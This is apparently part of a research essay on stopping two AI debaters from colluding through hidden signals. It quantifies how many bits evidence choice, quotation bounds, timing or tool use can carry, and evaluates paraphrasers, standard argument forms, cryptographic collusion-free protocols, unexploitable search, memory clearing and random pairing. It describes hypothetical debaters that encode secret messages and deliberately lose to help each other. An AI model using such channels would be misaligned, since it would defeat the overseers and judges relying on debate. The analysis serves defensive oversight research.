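Letting A approve the rewritten argument before B sees it is the obvious remedy, but it gives A another way to signal. If A can ask for another version, it can keep rejecting them until one happens to contain the right signal. A's choice among four versions can carry up to 2 bits, even if the paraphraser has no information about the code.

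A separate trusted model could check the rewritten argument instead and request a new version only if the meaning had changed. A could then not directly choose among the versions. But the checker would have to understand the argument well enough to notice, for example, the difference between drawing lots for seed and selecting farms at random.

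## Standard forms and debate rules that leave less room for signals

A paraphraser rewrites an argument after the debater has written it. A designer can also limit the debater's choices beforehand by requiring every argument to fit a standard form. Other rules apply to the debaters rather than the text, and restrict what they remember, whom they debate, what they learn about the results and when they write.

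### A standard form for arguments

A form for the wheat debate might work as follows:

1. The debater enters its claim, its reason and its evidence in separate fields, with no room for anything else.
2. A program puts the evidence in a set order, such as by page number in the trial's records.
3. The form fixes the number of claims in a speech and the length of each field.
4. A program checks every quotation against the records and rejects any that don't match.
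5. Where possible, the form allows only one way to express a given content. Every yield has the same unit and number of decimal places, for example, and claims about how farms got their seed come from a list.

The evidence example shows how much this helps. Debater A has eight equally good pieces of evidence and could originally present any three of them in any order.

| Rule | Options | Most bits |
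|---|---|---|
| Three pieces, any order | 336 | 8.4 |
| Three pieces, set order | 56 | 5.8 |
| One to three pieces, set order | 92 | 6.5 |
| One piece | 8 | 3 |
| All eight pieces, set order | 1 | 0 |

Fixing the order of the evidence still leaves A 5.8 bits for signaling, because A chooses which three of the eight pieces to present. A maximum of three pieces leaves more room than a requirement of exactly three, since A can also signal through the number it presents. The choice disappears completely only if A must present all eight, but the county official has time to check just a page or two.

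Checking quotations prevents misquotation, but A can still choose where a quotation starts and stops. A page of 20 sentences contains 210 unbroken passages of one or more sentences, so this choice can carry up to 7.7 bits. If A has to quote one whole paragraph and the page has four, the choice carries at most 2 bits.

Limiting the number of speeches caps the total information they can secretly carry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the standard result that *n* messages through a channel can carry at most *n* times the capacity of one, provided the channel treats each message separately. Three speeches with room for 5.8 bits each could therefore carry at most 17.4 bits.

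Dimgba and Williams describe a precedent for this approach in network security, where "wardens" normalize data packets so that fewer features of a packet can carry a signal. In their own tests on text, removing invisible formatting characters destroyed every message hidden in those characters but left messages hidden in the choice of words intact.

Their results also favor rules that apply to every speech. Automatically rewriting every text prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages hidden in synonyms. When only the texts flagged by a strict detector were rewritten, that number fell to one. In another test on 48 texts, a sender that could switch hiding methods after a failure got 19 bits through in the last round, while a sender that kept its first method got 10 through. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it's a reason to expect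 that debaters will move their signals to whichever field is still unrestricted.

### Why a few remaining bits can be enough

One experiment has tested a much stricter form than this one. In Dineen and colleagues' game, the sender chose one of four fixed summaries, so each message could carry at most 2 bits. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol models still communicated about 1.6 bits per message, as calculated with Roger and Greenblatt's formula.

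Allowing only one text worked much better. In the security task, the researchers replaced Sol's final summaries with a standard reply that was the same whichever connection was malicious. Correct choices fell from 98.8% to 27.5%, close to chance. One reply could replace every summary because they all described the same public report. But a designer can't write a debater's speeches in advance, because the debate depends on what the debater chooses to argue.

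In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) explains why reducing a channel's capacity may not reduce the harm it does. He starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A program that processes a customer's confidential data and sends a bill to the program's owner could hide some of the data in the amount of the bill. Lampson suggested removing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing their capacity.

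Schroeder de Witt argues that this advice is less reassuring when the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what to send and how the other will read it. They can spend the few bits they have left on whichever fact does the most damage. In his view, a limit on capacity implies a limit on harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
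- The sender and receiver lack the shared expectations they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of that fact.

Two capable copies of a model may well fail to meet the first two conditions. The third depends on how often A wants B to hold back. If A wants this in half of their debates, the instruction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the channel's capacity would have to be below 1 bit. If A wants it in one debate in ten, the limit is 0.47 bits, and in one debate in 1,000 it is 0.011 bits. The evidence field alone has a capacity of 5.8 bits, far above all of these limits. Schroeder de Witt's argument is theoretical, and a channel slightly below the limit could still give B a useful hint.

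### What the judge loses

Some limits do little harm. Irving and colleagues' debaters already made short statements, and Kenton and colleagues had to impose a word limit anyway because their judge favored long critiques. But a stricter format can hurt the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

A's false claim that the farms drew lots fits on one line. B's full answer needs the enrollment page, a soil survey and an explanation of how the two are connected. If the form allows only one piece of evidence per claim, B can show that the claim is false but not why the error matters for the yield.

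A list of permitted claims is riskier still, because its designer may not have thought of the flaw that should decide the debate. Adding an "other" field would solve this but would also bring back free text. A form with no room for qualifications can also make a true claim false. For example, "Yields rose by 12%, except on flooded farms" might be true, but it would be false without the exception.

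A designer could add restrictions one at a time to debates with known answers, and measure how often the judge still reaches the right verdict and how much information a colluding pair can still transmit. No one appears to have published such a test.

### Protocols with only one acceptable message

Cryptographers have taken the idea of one permitted form per content to its limit. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, looked for a way to play games such as poker without a trusted dealer and without letting cheats tell each other about their cards. The difficulty is that secure protocols need random numbers, and a cheat can pick "random" numbers that contain a message. Such messages can be impossible to detect, so the protocol prevents them instead. It has two phases:

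1. Before the deal, the players generate and commit to all the random numbers they will need. Cheats can signal during this phase, but they have no cards to signal about yet. At the end of it, the players exchange secret values in sealed envelopes, which gives each player a key that no accomplice could have known in advance.
2. During the game, all messages are public, and each move has exactly one acceptable message. A player also has to prove that it followed the rules. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true, and this too has only one acceptable version. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

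After choosing a move, the sender has no choice about the message, even though other players may be unable to predict it. The sender therefore can't use the message to convey anything that the move doesn't.

A move can still be a signal. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 sees three cards, each red or black, and publicly guesses the color of the first. Player 2 then guesses the color of the second without seeing it. If player 1 always guesses correctly, player 2 learns nothing about the second card and is right half the time. Player 1 could announce the second card's color instead, but its own guess would then be right only half the time. Player 1 has to give up accuracy to signal because it has only one good move, whereas a debater with 56 equally good selections of evidence can signal by choosing among them without weakening its case.

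*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) replaces the envelopes with a preparation phase in which each party publishes one message. The sender is then given a random bit to pass to the receiver while an observer watches but changes nothing. The protocol counts as steganography-free if the chance that the receiver guesses the bit and the observer also accepts the exchange is at most negligibly above one half. The paper's construction achieves this for proofs of statements with a unique witness, meaning that only one piece of secret information shows the statement to be true, as with a puzzle that has exactly one solution.

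#### Where arguments fall short

Natural-language argument fails to meet several of the conditions these protocols rely on:

- **One acceptable message.** A claim usually has many possible reasons and many pieces of supporting evidence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that their definition extends to statements with *k* witnesses by allowing *k* different transcripts. With 56 acceptable selections of evidence, that would bring back the 5.8 bits.
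- **A rule that a program can check.** No program can establish that an English argument is the one that the debater ought to have made.
- **An honest party during preparation.** Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that if both parties are dishonest from the start, their kind of protocol is impossible except for statements that a computer could check quickly without a proof. Two copies of a model could both be dishonest from the start.
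- **A game of limited length.** Lepinski and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail when players may repeat a game without a limit fixed in advance, because enough moves can eventually convey even what was in the envelopes. A word limit makes a single debate finite, but a series of debates may have no fixed end.

An overseer might try to solve the second problem by fixing the debater's random numbers beforehand and rerunning the model to check its text. This would catch tampering with the output, but if the signal came from the model itself, the second run would reproduce it. Schroeder de Witt points out more generally that there is usually no complete specification of correct behavior to check learned agents against.

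Debate meets one of Lepinski and colleagues' conditions, that every player sees every move. Their method could also help with the parts of a debate that work like a calculation, such as the random numbers in Holland and colleagues' protocol. But it lets players plan before the game, so it wouldn't remove a code that two copies already share.

### Randomizing the remaining choices

If a form can't remove a choice, a designer can try to make the debater choose at random. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a zero-sum game for this purpose. It concerns tasks with many good answers, where a misaligned AI could pick the ones that serve a hidden aim. A writer and a challenger play as follows:

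1. The challenger secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers as bad.
2. The writer produces an answer without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule accepts the answer, the writer wins.
4. If the rule rejects it, the challenger wins only by producing an acceptable answer that scores about as well.

Suppose the answers are A's 56 selections of evidence. The challenger does best by accepting one at random and rejecting the other 55, so the writer wins one time in 56. If the writer never used a particular selection, the challenger could accept only that one and win every time, so the writer must use all 56 equally often.

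This would stop a debater from always favoring the same evidence, but it wouldn't necessarily stop hidden messages. A could reserve 14 of the selections to mean "leave the third claim alone" and use them in the quarter of debates where it wanted B's silence, so every selection would still appear equally often. The proposal distinguishes hidden aims from hidden messages and sets hidden messages aside, in the expectation that blocking them would be the stronger result. The game could expose A's pattern if A's wishes depended on something the challenger also knew, such as the question under debate. But B might then be able to work out A's wishes without a message.

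Computing the ideal strategy is usually impractical, so the proposal would limit the challenger to rules that a short prompt can describe. Training could then ignore arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. Ignoring them is reasonable when the concern is harmful answers, but they are a natural place to hide a message.

#### If both players collude

According to the proposal, a writer and a challenger with the same misaligned goals might collude. In the evidence example, the challenger could accept every selection, letting the writer use whichever ones it liked. The challenger would give up a game it would otherwise win 55 times out of 56, so it would need a motive, as B does when it deliberately loses a debate. But if copies of a model have such a motive in debate, they would probably have it here too. The game helps only if the challenger is independent of the debaters,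 and a designer with a capable and independent challenger might do better to use that challenger as the opponent in the debate.

In the published discussion of the proposal, a critic objects that a challenger could also label good answers as bad, which would push an honest writer toward harmful answers about half the time. The reply is that harmful answers should be a small share of high-scoring answers, so a writer that chose evenly among them would seldom produce one. The critic would rather penalize the AI for departing from how a careful person would continue the text. This would keep debaters close to ordinary argument, but it would not penalize a signal that already looked ordinary.

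The proposal reports no experiments. One test suggested in the discussion is to train a model to write code with security flaws, train it further with the game, and see whether the flaws become as rare as they were before the first round of training.

*Unexploitable search* also considers a simpler method, in which a program draws a random rule that accepts only one answer in 2ᵏ. With *k* = 5, fewer than two of A's 56 selections would pass on average, and A could find them by checking all 56. A longer text has far more free choices, so *k* would have to be much larger. According to the proposal, it might have to be in the thousands. Finding an acceptable text takes about 2ᵏ attempts, which is already a million when *k* is 20, so the method might suit a short form but not free prose. It could also force A to leave out its best evidence if the selections weren't equally good.

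### Rules that leave the text alone

A designer can leave arguments unrestricted and instead remove other things that signaling needs. Dineen and colleagues tested the effects of memory and feedback, but only in models that shared a goal. No one appears to have tested random pairing or simultaneous statements as defenses against hidden messages.

#### No memory across debates

If the debaters' shared key is their history, deleting their records after each debate removes it. In the game with four summaries, accuracy fell nearly to chance when the researchers kept clearing the receiver's history. When they cleared only the sender's history, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, because the sender still tended to use one particular sentence for one value. Debaters both send and receive, so a designer would have to clear both histories.

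The rule also makes it harder for debaters to take turns losing, since a debater that forgets a betrayal can't punish it. But it doesn't remove codes or preferences already in the weights. Further training would act as another kind of memory, so a strict version of the rule would forbid the training during deployment that Buhl and colleagues propose. Debaters would also lose useful knowledge. B couldn't point out that A had made the same false claim last week, and both would have to reread the trial's records for every debate about them. The overseer should still keep the transcripts, because some signals show up only across many debates.

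#### Random pairing

Changing opponents at random removes the long relationship in which two debaters can develop a code and return favors. Suppose each of B's opponents is drawn at random from a pool of *K*, and only an opponent that B has betrayed stops cooperating with it. Betrayal then costs B only 1/*K* of its future gains. With the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for repeated debates, deliberately losing is worthwhile when

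*b* ≥ 2/(1 + *d*/(*K*(1 − *d*))),

where *b* is the value B places on a wrong verdict and *d* is the discount factor. For *d* = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.2 with a single opponent to 1.05 with ten and 1.83 with 100.

This protection disappears if the opponents are all copies of one model. They might share a code from the start, and B might expect all of them to cooperate. The pool therefore has to contain different models, which are expensive to train and may not be evenly matched. The designer would also have to hide the debaters' identities. A debater might still recognize an opponent by its style, though a standard form would make recognition harder.

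#### Withheld feedback

Withholding feedback makes it harder to learn a code by trial and error, as it did for the Sol pairs. In a debate, however, hiding the verdict may not be enough, because B's reply also gives A feedback. If B leaves the third claim alone, A can see that B may have read the signal, and a designer can't hide the reply without ending the debate.

Debate training also uses verdicts as rewards, so a designer can withhold them completely only after training. During training, the designer could instead report results in groups. If a debater learns only how many of its last ten debates it won, it gets at most 3.5 bits, compared with up to 10 if it learns each result. But grouping would also make it harder for honest debaters to learn which arguments work.

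#### Simultaneous statements

If both debaters write at the same time, neither can act on a signal in the other's current statement. With only one round, hidden messages could not affect the debate, but the debaters also could not rebut each other. With two rounds, either debater could still signal in its opening statement, and only signals in the last round would arrive too late to act on.

The last round is also where this rule does the most harm, because A could save its false claim for its final statement, when B would have no chance to challenge it. The designer could forbid new claims in the last round, but somebody would have to decide whether a claim was new or only restated an earlier one.

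Releasing both statements at a fixed time also hides how long each debater took to write. Lepinski and colleagues warn that their protocol doesn't prevent players from signaling through the timing of their messages. If A could choose among four clearly different delays, it could send 2 bits without changing a word. Ghanem points out that AI agents can also signal through their use of tools. If the debaters search the trial's records with a shared tool, the designer should make sure that B can't see which pages A has opened.
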